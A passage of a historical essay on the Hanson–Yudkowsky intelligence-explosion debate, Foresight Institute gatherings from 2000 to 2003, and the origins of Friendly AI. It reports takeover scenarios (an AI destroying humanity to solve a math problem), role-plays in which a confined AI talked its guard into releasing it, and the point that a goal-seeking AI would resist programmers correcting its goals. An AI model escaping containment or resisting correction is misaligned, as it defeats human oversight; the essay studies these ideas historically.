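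Growth could be local, with one project pulling far ahead, or spread across the economy, depending partly on how easily others could copy the leader. Hanson listed more than a dozen factors that affect the leader's advantage. It grows if early wins make later wins more likely, or if quality depends on a few crucial design choices. It shrinks if information leaks, or if competitors share standards or buy parts from one another. The ancestors of present-day life seem to have wiped out all rival forms of life on Earth, but farming and industry spread with much less inequality between winners and losers. Hanson thought this was mainly because information leaked more easily, and he expected the trend to continue.

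Yudkowsky accepted the list but chose different precedents. He asked what made Engelbart different from the two earlier occasions on which something had taken over the world, by which he meant the first replicating life and the human brain, not farming or industry. Humans surpassed other apes without needing to trade with them or learn from them. If AI is like farming, neighbours can copy it, but if it is like the human brain, they may not be able to.

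The two men also disagreed about what makes a mind capable. Hanson admired Cyc, the huge database of common-sense facts that Douglas Lenat began after EURISKO. He concluded from Lenat's experience that architecture is overrated and that AIs learn slowly mainly because they know so little. If most of an AI's ability comes from its knowledge and skills, projects can trade and copy them, and the whole industry improves together.

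Yudkowsky thought architecture mattered more than content. A chimpanzee raised among people has access to much of human culture but can't absorb most of it, because its brain lacks the right design. He also expected AIs with different designs to have trouble using each other's knowledge, so a successful project would gain little from trading with others. The chimpanzee example shows that a poor architecture can keep a mind from using content, but it doesn't show how much further improvements in architecture matter once several projects have a design that works.

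**What counts as evidence.** In 1998, Hanson asked Yudkowsky which other kinds of growth he would accept as relevant comparisons, suggesting economies, cities, animal learning and scientific progress. They still disagreed about this ten years later. Hanson wanted to use concepts that researchers had already tested on many cases, as economists had tested theories of growth. He distrusted new ones, such as recursion, that Yudkowsky had devised largely to describe an event that hadn't happened.

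Yudkowsky replied that a trend can continue only while its causes stay the same. Human brains of roughly the same design had produced every case in economic history, so those cases couldn't show what would happen when the design began to change. He favoured the "weak inside view", his term for reasoning from causes to a rough conclusion without claiming to know dates or exact rates.

Each method had a weakness the other man could exploit. Hanson had plenty of data on growth within eras but only two transitions between them, so his forecast of a third was itself a long extrapolation. Yudkowsky could say that any past loop that stalled wasn't recursive enough, so it was hard to find a historical case that would count against him.

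He also argued that a gradual takeoff would be an unlikely coincidence. Once improvements feed back into the improver, he expected the process either to fizzle out or to run away. He thought it would pass through the "soft takeoff keyhole" between the two only if returns diminished at exactly the right rate. In the model, his claim is that k is unlikely to be exactly 1. But takeoff can be gradual over a limited period even if k is not exactly 1. After five years, ability is about 9 with k = 0.9, 12 with k = 1 and 18 with k = 1.1, and an observer would find it hard to tell which curve it was following.

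Neither persuaded the other, and they debated the question again in person in 2011.

### Returns on thinking

Two years later, Yudkowsky tried to put the disagreement in a form that evidence could settle. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013), he called the central issue "returns on cognitive reinvestment". An AI can use its thinking to get more or faster hardware or better algorithms, which then let it do more thinking. The returns are how much thinking capacity it gains relative to the thinking it puts in.

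He illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. A chain reaction's growth depends on how many new neutrons each neutron leads to, on average. Physicists also call this number k, but it is a multiplication factor, not the exponent in the equation above. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1. Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes. It was that slow only because a few of the neutrons arrived late. If k had been 1.0006 without counting those late neutrons, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

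Yudkowsky then described three possible outcomes for AI:

- **Fizzle (k below 1).** Each extra unit of performance takes exponentially more work, so an AI that invests w units gets back only log(w). If w is 1,000, the first return is 6.908. Reinvesting it raises the return to 6.915, and after that it hardly changes.
- **Combustion (k slightly above 1).** AI adds to a world economy that already reinvests its discoveries. Growth speeds up gradually, and no single AI contributes more than a tiny fraction of the progress. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, but noted that Hanson hadn't confirmed it.
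- **Explosion (k well above 1).** An AI rewrites its software or acquires far more hardware within a short time, without waiting for new factories. When those gains run out, it is clever enough to develop nanotechnology and build faster processors.

His main evidence for the third case was human evolution. Evolving from *Homo erectus* to modern humans didn't take ten times as long as evolving from earlier apes to *Homo erectus*, so better brains apparently didn't require exponentially more selection. He admitted that this was a drastic simplification. The evidence also concerns how hard it was for natural selection to improve a brain, and an engineer might find the same improvements much easier or harder.

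*Why AI may not foom* objects that the comparison with a reactor also leaves out how long each cycle takes. If every round of improvement makes an AI 1 per cent better, it needs about 70 rounds to double its ability. That takes about three days at an hour a round, but almost six years at a month a round. Both processes have the same k, but only the faster one would leave people no time to react.

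Yudkowsky proposed that each side write down its curve and say which historical observations would prove it wrong. He presented this as an open problem and didn't claim to have measured the returns. In 2013 nobody had a curve that both he and Hanson would accept. Researchers have since tried to estimate the returns for AI software, for example in Forethought's *Will AI R and D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion*.

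## What did conferences and reviews of drafts change?

After ten years of argument, Hanson and Yudkowsky still disagreed about as much as when they started, partly because neither could run an experiment that the other would accept. Without such an experiment, people can still look for mistakes by presenting an argument to informed critics in person, or by posting a draft and asking readers to criticize it. The Foresight Institute and its circle did both, most intensively between the spring of 2000 and the summer of 2001.

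### A weekend in Palo Alto

The Foresight Institute held its spring 2000 Senior Associates Gathering, the regular meeting for its long-term supporters, in Palo Alto on 19–21 May and called it "Confronting Singularity". Foresight's announcement, *Engines of Creation 2000* (2000), invited 200 people. It mentioned the view that a singularity is a point "beyond which our best projections are useless", and said that Foresight disagreed.

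Foresight had a practical reason to disagree, because it hoped to influence the outcome by changing the starting conditions, which requires some idea of where different conditions lead. Vinge might have answered that people can plan for the years before a singularity but not for the years after it. Much of the programme concerned the years before, with sessions on patents, surveillance and encrypted money, so the disagreement was probably smaller than it appears from the announcement.

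A place at the gathering cost $395 for people who booked by 1 March, $495 until 1 May and $595 after that, according to the Foresight Institute's *Spring 2000 Senior Associates Gathering "Confronting Singularity" Registration Information* (2000). Grigg (2000) passed the invitation on to the Extropians list in *a coming gathering of Senior Associates at the Foresight Institute*, and complained that he was missing all the fun "by being poor and living in Alaska". Eugene Leitl thought the money would be much better spent on the right books.

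Foresight Institute's *Spring 2000 Senior Associates Gathering "Confronting Singularity" Process Description* (2000) sets out a plan for avoiding lectures. Groups of 5 to 50 people would each take a question and produce a result, such as a recommendation, a warning or an unresolved controversy. A volunteer called a "memetic engineer" would record the discussion and take the notes to a production team called the Assembler. Another team, the Brain, would decide which later sessions should receive them. A later group would criticise the notes, then either extend them or start on something new. The gathering was supposed to produce an action plan with goals, dates and commitments by Sunday night.

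This was a sensible way to get each idea examined by people who hadn't thought of it. But the organisers had scheduled more than a hundred groups in at least a dozen parallel tracks. With 200 people present, each track had about 17 people.

### The sessions planned on AI

Foresight Institute's *Spring 2000 Senior Associates Gathering "Confronting Singularity" Expanded Topics List* (2000) includes preparatory notes for many of the sessions. The AI developer Peter Voss was to record a session on the risks of runaway AI. In his notes, he asked participants to assume that AI with human-level intelligence was possible and would probably arrive within 5 to 30 years, by design or by accident. Such an AI could redesign itself much better than people could and could reprogram its main goals.

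Voss found it hard to see how anyone could contain, control or outsmart such a machine, so he asked whether anyone could predict what it would want. People might imagine themselves in its position and work out what values a rational mind would adopt. They might also consider how its surroundings would affect its view of humans, or whether some deeply embedded motivation would ultimately direct its choices. The first approach works only if good reasoning leads very different minds to similar values, and Voss doesn't argue in his notes that it does.

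Nick Bostrom was to record a session on robotics, with Marvin Minsky as a tentative guest. The session notes divided AI into hardware, software and the equipment for sensing and acting, and treated the last as trivial. Estimates of the computing power needed to match a brain ran from 10^14 operations a second, Hans Moravec's figure, to 10^17 or more. These figures differ by a factor of a thousand, or about ten doublings, so if computers doubled in speed every two years, the choice of estimate would move the date when they matched a brain by about twenty years. According to the notes, nanotechnology was expected to exceed either figure and to provide new ways of scanning the brain, which might supply the software.

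The notes then covered the question that had divided Hanson and Yudkowsky in 1998, whether a self-enhancing AI would improve at a runaway pace until it was superintelligent or meet diminishing returns and improve slowly. Hanson was to lead a session on singularity economics, including the history and theory of growth and the prospects for a dramatic acceleration in the next half-century.

J. Storrs Hall proposed a session on machine ethics called "Machine Rights". He started from Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which put human welfare first. Corporations hire the finest minds available to get around tax laws, and Hall thought it silly to expect extremely intelligent machines to treat their rules differently. He wanted machines that would prefer to do the right thing. He admitted moral philosophers couldn't agree on what ethics is, but mentioned a new theory of moral knowledge that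 might help.

In his notes for another session, on complex systems, Hall raised a problem for anyone who wanted to evolve an AI, as Leitl did that same week. Designers who use evolution don't have to specify what they want, because they only need to recognise it when it appears. Hall asked whether the lack of a specification would leave them unable to verify the systems they most needed to trust.

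Other sessions touched on AI more briefly. One, with Bill Joy as a tentative guest, was about whether anyone debugging the code of a human-level AI should take the Hippocratic oath. In another, participants would make a "survival kit" for accelerating change or a countdown calendar to the singularity.

### What happened there

Many of the names on the topics list were tentative, and some of those people didn't come. Brian Atkins, who would help found the Singularity Institute two months later, reported to the Extropians list on 26 May that Minsky and Ray Kurzweil were among the no-shows. Joy did attend, and he appears with Drexler, Ralph Merkle and Neil Jacobstein in the photographs on Foresight Institute's *Spring 2000 Foresight/IMM Senior Associates Gathering* (2000).

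Hanson confirmed that he ran his session on singularity economics and another on the economics of nanotechnology, but said there were too many parallel tracks for his experience to be representative. No report of the sessions by Voss, Bostrom or Hall has turned up, so their notes are evidence of what people in the community wanted to discuss, but not of what anyone concluded.

Atkins thought the gathering was great for meeting people and finding funding, but he learned little. The discussions were noisy and chaotic, and most participants seemed less informed than the better members of the Extropians list. He was surprised by how conservative they were, and met "VERY FEW people actually interested in trying to accelerate the singularity". That complaint partly reflects his own aims, since someone could take the singularity seriously without wanting to accelerate it. He was also disappointed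 that Foresight seemed likely to stay focused on nanotechnology.

Others agreed about the noise, and Don Klemencic suggested portable partitions to absorb the sound. He and Hanson both enjoyed the informal conversations most. Hanson wondered about a conference with no schedule, just a large room full of whiteboards, chairs and snacks. In *extropian sociality*, Broderick (2000) wrote that his main pleasure was meeting people he knew from the list, including Yudkowsky and Hanson. Those two, who had been opponents in 1998, were therefore at the same event, although none of these accounts mentions a debate between them.

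The most precise surviving record of what participants believed about AI comes from a betting market that the Foresight Institute set up at the 1999 gathering. It used Hanson's "idea futures" scheme, in which traders buy and sell coupons that pay 100 if a claim turns out to be true. If the highest bid is 52 and the lowest asking price is 55, the implied probability is between 52 and 55 per cent.

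Foresight Institute's *Idea Futures Activity at the 2000 Senior Associates Gathering* (2000) reports that a Friday evening discussion of uploading and AI led to two new claims. Uploading means copying the structure of a particular brain into a computer.

| Claim | Odds after the gathering |
|---|---|
| The first intelligence in a computer will be an upload | 52–55% |
| An upload will happen before 2030 | 20–60% |
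| World production will double between 2025 and 2030 | 25–50% |

The odds on the first claim conflicted with the conclusion in the notes for the gathering's session on uploading that the evidence strongly suggested AI would be easier than uploading and come first. Hanson had created the third claim in 1999 to detect a change in the growth of the world economy. Doubling in five years requires growth of about 15 per cent a year, compared with less than 5 per cent for the usual fifteen-year doubling. After the 1999 gathering, the odds on this third claim had been 30–38 per cent.

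Participants added only $1,300 to the whole market that weekend, or $6.50 for each of the 200 places, so a range of 20 to 60 may mean only that hardly anyone wanted to trade. But traders did respond to one another. When one became convinced that somebody would soon win a Foresight prize for nanotechnology and bought every coupon on offer for less than 90, others quickly brought the price back down.

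No public copy of the promised action plan has turned up. One may exist, since the Foresight Institute kept the full record of the previous year's meeting on a password-protected site, according to its *1999 Foresight Gathering "Group Genius" Weekend* (1999). Documents connect only one change to a particular participant, and it concerns nanotechnology. Joy's suggestion about insurance went into the discussion of the Foresight Guidelines.

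In the 1998 discussion of Vinge's essay that Hanson organised, participants kept to one topic and got Vinge to narrow his claims. By comparison, the Palo Alto gathering had far more people but spread them over more than a hundred topics in a weekend. This helped people find collaborators, but it wasn't well suited to making someone defend a particular step in an argument.

### Other meetings, from 2000 to 2003

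Seven weeks before the Palo Alto gathering, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter held a free public symposium at Stanford called "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?" Kurzweil, Moravec, Joy and John Holland, the inventor of genetic algorithms, were the main speakers, and Merkle was on the panel. Christine Peterson sent the announcement to friends of Foresight. She expected the discussion to get heated and asked them to help keep the tone friendly. Engelbart (2000) forwarded the announcement to his mailing list in *Hofstadter's Saturday, April 1st, Special*.

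The Integrity Papers' *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?* (2000), an audience member's account, estimates that 700 to 800 people attended. Kurzweil mocked Joy with an invented press release in which Joy gave up all software and hardware development in case it harmed the world. Half an hour later, Kurzweil conceded that some caution was probably wise. Joy asked Merkle whether nanotechnology was mainly offensive or defensive, and the writer thought Merkle evaded the question. Hofstadter said afterwards that he hadn't heard anything new.

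The symposium drew out some scepticism. A report to the Extropians list described Holland as highly sceptical of Kurzweil's and Moravec's predictions. Its writer also found a weakness in Merkle's proposal to control replicators with broadcast instructions, since someone could exploit security bugs in the replicators to send them harmful instructions.

The Foresight Institute returned to a more conventional format that autumn, inviting 150 people to Palo Alto for 8–10 September (Foresight Institute, 2000). The programme, *2000 Fall Foresight Gathering*, allotted each speaker 20 minutes, followed by 10 minutes of questions and 15 minutes of informal conversation. Vinge was to speak on the Sunday morning. The afternoon speakers were to include Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, then John Smart, who ran a group called SingularityWatch, and then Yudkowsky. Minsky, listed as "PROBABLE", had the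 next slot.

This time Minsky came, and in October Yudkowsky wrote about Minsky's reaction. As Yudkowsky remembered it, Minsky said that an AI asked to solve the Goldbach conjecture, a famous problem in number theory, might wipe out humanity to stop people interfering with its work. Yudkowsky thought Minsky had learned nothing from the talk and didn't want to discuss the matter, and said he had "written him off unless something new pops up".

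The programme had advertised the talk as a plan to make machine intelligence happen sooner, but Atkins described it afterwards as a talk on Friendly AI. By November, Atkins wanted an organisation that would do for AI what Foresight did for nanotechnology. In *AI safeguards*, More (2000) replied that he had already put the subject on the agenda for an early 2001 retreat of the Extropy Institute, the Extropians' organisation. The Palo Alto meetings showed Atkins that Foresight was unlikely to take on the job, but they weren't the origin of the Singularity Institute, since Yudkowsky had been planning something like it in 1999.

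At the gathering of 20–22 April 2001, Bostrom gave a talk titled "Bangs, Whimpers, Shrieks, and Crunches: How Things Could Go Horribly Wrong" (Future of Humanity Institute, 2015). Three weeks later, he told the Extropians that he had a presentable version of the paper and would give it again at a conference in Berlin (Bostrom, 2001, *Existential Risks*). The journal version followed in 2002. Of the papers that passed through these meetings, this one moved in the most orderly way from talk to public draft to journal.

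The Singularity Institute ran a special interest group on the singularity at the same gathering. Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* included the invitation and a statement that the Singularity Institute's long-term purpose was to "directly implement the Singularity" by building a seed AI. The group gave people who wanted to speed things up a place on the programme, a year after Atkins had found hardly any of them.

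The mood at the Extropians' own conferences was enthusiastic. Kurzweil opened Extro-5 in June 2001 with a preview of his next book, *The Singularity Is Near*. Reason's *Live from Extro-5*, a sympathetic report, says that technological optimism "pervaded all the sessions". Such an audience can find errors in an argument's details but is less likely to question premises it shares with the speaker. Yudkowsky spoke at Foresight again in 2003.

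### Drexler's case for hypertext publishing

Some people around Foresight thought better publishing software could do what meetings couldn't. Drexler argued for this in a chapter of *Engines of Creation* on hypertext, which is text with links that a reader can follow on a computer. He developed the argument in a 1987 essay, *Hypertext Publishing and the Evolution of Knowledge*. He started from the idea that knowledge grows as people propose ideas and critics weed out the bad ones. If criticism is slow, expensive or hard to find, bad ideas survive longer.

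Paper publishing makes criticism laborious, slow and hard to find. Suppose a magazine prints a mistaken claim about assemblers and 50,000 people read it. A chemist who spots the mistake has to write a reply, find an editor who will take it and wait months for it to appear. If it appears in a different publication, only a few of the original readers will see it. Someone who finds the magazine in a library ten years later won't know that the reply exists.

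Drexler wanted a public system in which anyone could link a criticism to the exact passage it concerned, and later readers of the passage would see the link. The chemist could reply the same afternoon, the author could attach an answer, and readers could compare the two. The software would filter out worthless comments, for example by showing readers only those recommended by people they trusted.

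Another benefit he saw was that when criticism is easy to publish and find, its absence becomes evidence for a claim. A prominent claim that has stood for years with no good objection attached is more likely to be true than one that has no reply in the same magazine. But this works only if competent critics read the claim and think it worth answering. Most academic AI researchers never read the seed AI papers, so their silence is weak evidence that the papers were right.

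The World Wide Web didn't provide what Drexler wanted, because a critic can link to a page but the page's readers can't see the link. Foresight tried to fix this with Crit, an annotation program written by Ka-Ping Yee, which it also used for the Guidelines. Only readers who opened a page through Crit's server saw the comments, so a critic still couldn't reach most of the page's readers.

The Foresight Institute used Crit to collect comments on drafts around the May 2000 gathering. On its news page, *Name This Server!*, it asked attendees to read or skim Robert Freitas's paper on runaway replicators beforehand and to comment through Crit or on the site. It also announced there that version 2.0a of Yudkowsky's *Coding a Transhuman AI* was "available for review".

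Freitas's paper was much better suited to this kind of review than Yudkowsky's. Freitas argued from quantities such as the heat a replicator gives off, so a reader with some physics could check one calculation without accepting the rest of the paper. Yudkowsky described parts of a mind that nobody had built, and it was difficult to say what would count as an error in his description of any of them.

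### Following Yudkowsky's drafts

Yudkowsky hoped to have the paper ready for the gathering. He announced it to the Extropians a few minutes after midnight on 18 May and said he would take it to Foresight if he could print it out. The gathering began on the evening of the 19th, so people had less than two days beforehand to read the paper, which was 180 kilobytes long, or perhaps as many as 30,000 words.

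The Extropians therefore argued about the codic cortex, the AI's proposed sense for code, while Yudkowsky was in Palo Alto with some of the people best placed to question him. On 24 May, three days after the gathering ended, he replied that the codic cortex sees code and doesn't write it. The review prompted this clarification because several readers had misunderstood what the codic cortex was for, but his reply didn't change the design.

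By October Yudkowsky had reached version 2.2. Ben Goertzel, who was developing an AI called Webmind, had read it and was discussing it with him on SL4. Goertzel seemed to expect a Friendly AI to gain intelligence slowly and keep working within a human economy. Yudkowsky hoped either to convince him that a very rapid rise was more likely or to get him to agree that it made sense to "overdesign" for one.

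The second option works well when nobody can settle a disagreement. An engineer can build a bridge to survive a flood without believing that a flood will come. Yudkowsky's next major draft has a section on assumptions that are "conservative" in this sense, such as the assumption that people can't forcibly constrain an AI. Goertzel may have prompted the section, or Yudkowsky may already have been thinking along those lines when they corresponded.

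That draft was about Friendly AI. In September 2000, Yudkowsky had told readers that he was taking time off from *Coding a Transhuman AI* to write a small additional paper. Yudkowsky (2001) announced an "open commentary" version in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* on 18 April 2001, again two days before a Foresight gathering. By then the paper had grown to 740 kilobytes, more than twice as long as the rest of *Coding a Transhuman AI*.

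Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, launched the finished version eight weeks later, on 15 June, after several intermediate ones. Their tables of contents differ in several ways:

| | April version | June version |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Part of *Coding a Transhuman AI* | Separate document that readers can follow on its own |
| Opening of the design chapter | "Generic goal systems" | New part called "Cleanly Friendly Goal Systems" |
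| Learning from what programmers tell the AI | In a late section on how goals refer to the outside world | Moved into the new opening part |
| Name of one component | "Causal rewrite semantics" | "Causal validity semantics" |
| Heading on AI rebellion | "just plain silly" | "Absurdity" |
| Glossary | None listed | 46 pages in the copy that MIRI later reissued |
| Policy headings | Regulation and relinquishment marked minus, selective support plus | Unchanged |

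Most of these changes would make a very long document easier to follow. A newcomer gets the cleaner case first and can look up unfamiliar terms. Readers might have requested some of the changes, but the contents pages don't link any of them to a particular comment. Both versions include the main parts of the design and the policy headings, so the eight weeks of open commentary apparently didn't persuade Yudkowsky to drop anything large.

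The list of frequently asked questions has the clearest connection with readers. Yudkowsky drew it from questions he had often heard on mailing lists over the years, and in April he asked people to check it before sending comments. This spared him from answering the same objection repeatedly. It also left him to decide which questions were basic and whether he had answered them.

The finished paper also discusses an example much like Minsky's, in which an AI asked to solve the Riemann hypothesis, another famous mathematical problem, turns the whole solar system into computing equipment and exterminates humanity along the way. Yudkowsky replies that the story works only because everyone who hears it knows that the AI's behaviour is unfriendly. He thought that if an AI fully understood how people make such judgements, there might be no need to compromise on the design.

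Yudkowsky already had a name for the problem in this passage the previous autumn, when Minsky made his remark. In his October message, he described Minsky as stuck at the stage of "subgoal-stomping-on-a-supergoal", meaning that a step towards a goal destroys something more important. Minsky may have suggested the mathematical version of the example, but he didn't introduce Yudkowsky to the problem.

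*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* was published five years after it was drafted, in a collection on artificial general intelligence that Goertzel co-edited. Its basic structure didn't change in that time. No other seed AI paper came closer to ordinary academic publication, but Goertzel had been discussing Yudkowsky's ideas with him since 2000.

### What the reviewers could not do

Open review let hundreds of people, including programmers, an economist and people trying to build AI, see a draft on the day its author finished it. The discussions were public, unlike most journal referees' reports, so a reader today can see what Finney didn't understand in May 2000 and how others tried to answer him.

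People could comment on a draft without reading it, and some of those who replied to Yudkowsky in May 2000 did. Nobody could make him respond, either. A journal editor could have refused to publish until he addressed Minsky's objection, but without an editor he could dismiss Minsky. He later chose to answer a similar objection in print.

The praise was also easier to find than the criticism. *Creating Friendly AI* opens with endorsements from Drexler and Goertzel, who called it the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in many years, but Goertzel's doubts about how fast an AI would improve were in a mailing list archive. A system like the one Drexler had proposed would have let a reader find both the praise and the doubts from the same page of the paper.

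Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, came closer to being an independent referee. In May 2003 he posted a critique of *Creating Friendly AI* and two related documents. His first objection, preserved in Yudkowsky's reply, was that the Singularity Institute failed to recognise how important politics was to making AI safe. According to *SIAI critique*, Hibbard's page on the dispute, a defender of the documents said they were about minds that derive their own values. Hibbard answered that values can only be derived from other values.

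The Singularity Institute asked him to draft an enforceable regulation, and he did. This was more of a response than most earlier critics got, but the paper itself didn't change, and the copy MIRI later reissued is still version 1.0. Goertzel suggested that the two sides really disagreed about how quickly the singularity would develop, which he and Yudkowsky had argued about in 2000.

The Foresight community knew of a more formal procedure, the science court, proposed by the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz. Advocates on each side of a technical dispute would state their factual claims and question each other's evidence before impartial judges, who would report which claims had held up. Drexler had recommended something similar in *Engines of Creation*, and Neil Jacobstein listed the science court among the tools for his session at the May 2000 gathering. Nobody is known to have convened one for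 a seed AI paper.

Judges would have had little evidence to examine in any case. Much of the dispute over the codic cortex was about what a program could do, and someone could have tested a small part of it. A programmer might have built a perceiver for a single feature, such as a pointer that can never be null, and checked whether it helped another program find improvements that an ordinary compiler missed. Success wouldn't have shown that a seed AI was possible, but failure would have lent some support to Finney's objection. The reviewers had only the text, and when the Singularity Institute cancelled Flare in 2003, they still had no working part of a seed AI to test.

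## When and why did the aim shift from building such an AI to making it safe?

When the Singularity Institute cancelled Flare in 2003, it still intended to build a self-improving AI, but only after solving the problem of what goals to give it. In 2000 Yudkowsky had wanted any superintelligence as soon as possible, because he expected it to work out for itself what was right. By 2004 he thought that anyone who built one without first solving the problem of its goals would most likely kill everybody. Most of this change happened between the summer of 2000 and early 2003, and his later account of it can be checked against his dated writing from the period.

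### The plan of January 2000

In March 1999, Yudkowsky started a mailing list for "Singularitarians", people who work to bring about greater-than-human intelligence. The announcement, *LIST: Singularitarians*, describes them as wanting to do so "as fast as possible". In *The Plan to Singularity*, posted on 1 January 2000, Yudkowsky proposed a seed AI that would improve itself until it could "decide what to do next". In the plan's overview, he left the AI to choose its own goals.

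He did plan for trouble from people. He had once meant to run the final program across the Internet, but dropped the idea largely because it would have given regulators and protesters a target. If governments regulated AI anyway, he wanted his supporters to be ready to evade the rules, and he thought some laws might force the project to move to Australia or even China.

On the same day, Yudkowsky (2000) published a kind of creed, *The Singularitarian Principles*. In it, he considers what to do if people somehow knew that any superintelligence would exterminate humanity. He thought that creating one might still be a goal all of humanity could share, because dying to create something better seemed less pointless than dying of old age or in a nanotechnological war. He revised the text in April 2001, so this passage may not have been in the first edition.

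Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute on 27 July 2000, but descriptions of its first aim conflict. The organisation, which has called itself MIRI since 2013, now gives its original goal as "accelerating progress towards smarter-than-human AI". Its tax returns for 2000 to 2006, quoted in Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, give its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence".

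The returns don't show that the founders had Friendly AI in mind that July. A charity normally files a return after the end of the year it covers, so the first would date from 2001 at the earliest. By then, Yudkowsky had been writing about Friendly AI since September 2000. In the spring of 2001, the Institute was still telling Foresight's members that its long-term purpose was to "directly implement the Singularity". MIRI's description of the founding is therefore probably right, and the founders probably added "Friendly" within about a year.

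### Why a superintelligence would be good

Yudkowsky explained his early optimism in a series of blog posts in 2008. In one of them, *That Tiny Note of Discord*, he describes an argument that he had worked out in the late 1990s and considered almost a proof. It ran roughly as follows:

1. Either some actions really are right, or none are.
2. If none are, it makes no moral difference what anyone does, so nobody needs to plan for that case.
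3. If some are, a superintelligence would understand which ones better than people do, and would do them.
4. So building a superintelligence is right if anything is.

Step 3 assumes that a superintelligence would understand morality better than people do, which may well be true, but also that this understanding would make it act on it. Yudkowsky later decided that his mistake was to treat "right" as meaning whatever an argument could persuade every possible mind to do. A nurse who learns that a treatment causes needless pain stops giving it because she already cares about pain, but a program could predict the pain just as accurately and contain nothing that would make it stop.

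The first problem he noticed was with step 2. In 2000 he realized that some people would rather an AI didn't kill them even if nothing was really right or wrong. He could reply that in that case it wouldn't be right to respect their wishes either. But they would still have a reason to oppose his project and support one that did respect their wishes, and he hated the idea of anyone fighting over the singularity. He also felt he owed something to Brian Atkins, who was funding the Institute and presumably didn't want to die. So he began to work out a fallback morality that programmers could give an AI in case it found no true one.

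Texts from the time support this account fairly well. According to the 2008 post, Yudkowsky had no idea that the fallback would be particularly difficult or slow to write. In September 2000, he expected to write only a small paper, but it was book length by the time he released it for comment on 18 April 2001.

The next day he revised the *Principles*, writing that he had once been "sure that superintelligent meant super-ethical". He still called this "probably true", but no longer claimed to know whether such ethics would look like kindness to a human. This means he had written a book-length work on giving an AI good goals while still thinking it would probably find good goals by itself. That fits his later description of Friendly AI as a contingency plan, which let him admit first a small chance that he was wrong, then a larger one, without giving up everything at once.

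Yudkowsky's recollections suggest when his first doubt arose. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) says he made a huge mistake about morality at sixteen and did not acknowledge the problem until he was twenty. He turned 21 on 11 September 2000. If the Institute already existed and he was also worrying about Atkins's support for it, the doubt must have come in its first six or seven weeks.

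The two accounts differ on what he thought next. In 2004 he remembered asking at once what would happen if the programmers didn't get the AI's morality right on the first try. In 2008 he remembered noticing what seemed a minor hole in a philosophical argument and taking years to see how serious it was. The 2008 account is less flattering to him and fits the *Principles* of April 2001 better.

### From a contingency plan to a condition

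For some time, the new idea did little to change his plans. He dropped the open-source AI industry proposed in the 1999 plan, but he still opposed regulation and still expected the Institute to start coding as soon as it had the money.

In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) describes the moment this changed. He realised that he had spent six years avoiding any real change of plan, and that he had to say, "I don't know how to do this yet." A reader's comment on the post dates this realisation to late 2002, while *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age* (Yudkowsky and Ruby) dates the final step to 2003.

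In a message of 9 December 2002, Yudkowsky said he would like to see research organisations work on raising human intelligence, if anyone would pay at least $100 million a year. He thought nobody would, which was why the Institute was "for Artificial Intelligence". In *The Plan to Singularity* he had called AI the best candidate for creating the singularity. He doesn't mention changing his mind about AI in the 2002 message, but its tone is less enthusiastic than the plan's.

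In April 2003, he told SL4 that the Institute needed "extremely bright programmers" and that he hoped to attract them with a book about rationality. He was still recruiting people to build an AI, but he now thought they would need a good deal of preparation first.

### Goals that a machine can be wrong about

In *Creating Friendly AI*, a book-length paper from June 2001, Yudkowsky defined Friendliness by what an AI does. Any AI that can make plans in the real world should benefit people and not harm them, however much it improves. He therefore ruled out safeguards that work only while the AI is unintelligent or misinformed. For example, programmers couldn't rely on convincing an AI that they could read its every thought, because it would eventually discover that they couldn't.

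He also assumed that nobody could restrain an AI by force. According to Timelines, he acted as a confined AI in two role-plays, in March and July 2002, and both times the person guarding it let it out.

The popular alternative was a short list of absolute rules, like Asimov's laws of robotics. Yudkowsky understood the appeal of a rule that no AI may ever kill a human, since any exception might become a loophole. But he asked whether a doctor who gives a dying patient a lethal injection at the patient's request is unfriendly.

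Many rules also depend on factual beliefs that may be wrong. Yudkowsky imagined a planet where two parties, the Dexters and the Sinisters, both want fewer accidents but disagree about which side of the road is safer to drive on. A traffic-control AI given the rule "keep right" will obey it even if driving on the left would save lives, whereas one given the aim of reducing accidents can find out which side is safer.

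But programmers can get the aim wrong too. An AI whose only goal was to prevent accidents might forbid all travel. An ordinary goal-seeking system can correct a mistaken step towards its goal by learning more about the world, but it has no reason to question the goal itself. According to Alignment Forum's *Creating Friendly AI*, a structurally Friendly system was meant to overcome its programmers' errors even in its highest goals and the philosophy behind them.

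Yudkowsky mainly proposed that the AI should treat its stated goals as evidence about what the programmers were trying to describe, so that it could be wrong about its goals just as it could be wrong about the weather. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a hospital's AI assigns a 90 per cent probability to its programmers wanting it to relieve pain whether or not the patient agrees, and 10 per cent to their wanting it to do so only with the patient's consent. It sedates a patient who had refused, and a programmer objects. If such an objection is 20 times as likely under the second goal as under the first, the odds change from 9 to 1 for the first goal to 20 to 9 for the second. The AI now assigns a 69 per cent probability to needing the patient's consent.

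An AI with a fixed goal of relieving pain would treat the same objection as an obstacle, because heeding it would leave more people in pain. The AI in the example has a reason to listen, and even to ask before it acts.

The AI would also examine how it acquired each goal, which Yudkowsky called "causal validity semantics". If a goal came from a typing error or a bug, the AI should discount it, because the programmers never meant it.

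All this depends on the AI continuing to treat what people tell it as evidence, even after it rewrites itself. When an AI decides whether to adopt a new version of itself, it has only its present goals to judge by. If it wants to protect people, it will reject a version that doesn't, because that version would leave fewer people safe. The same reasoning also preserves bad goals, since an AI with a mistaken goal has an equally good reason to stop its programmers from changing it. In 2004 Yudkowsky described the problem as finding a goal system that people can correct and that remains correctable as the AI modifies itself.

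An AI could also damage its goals by accident while rewriting itself. If each rewrite had a 99.9 per cent chance of leaving the goals intact, they would have only about a 37 per cent chance of surviving a thousand rewrites. Testing a change on a sample of inputs might be enough when a rare error only makes the AI slower, but a single error in its goals could be permanent.

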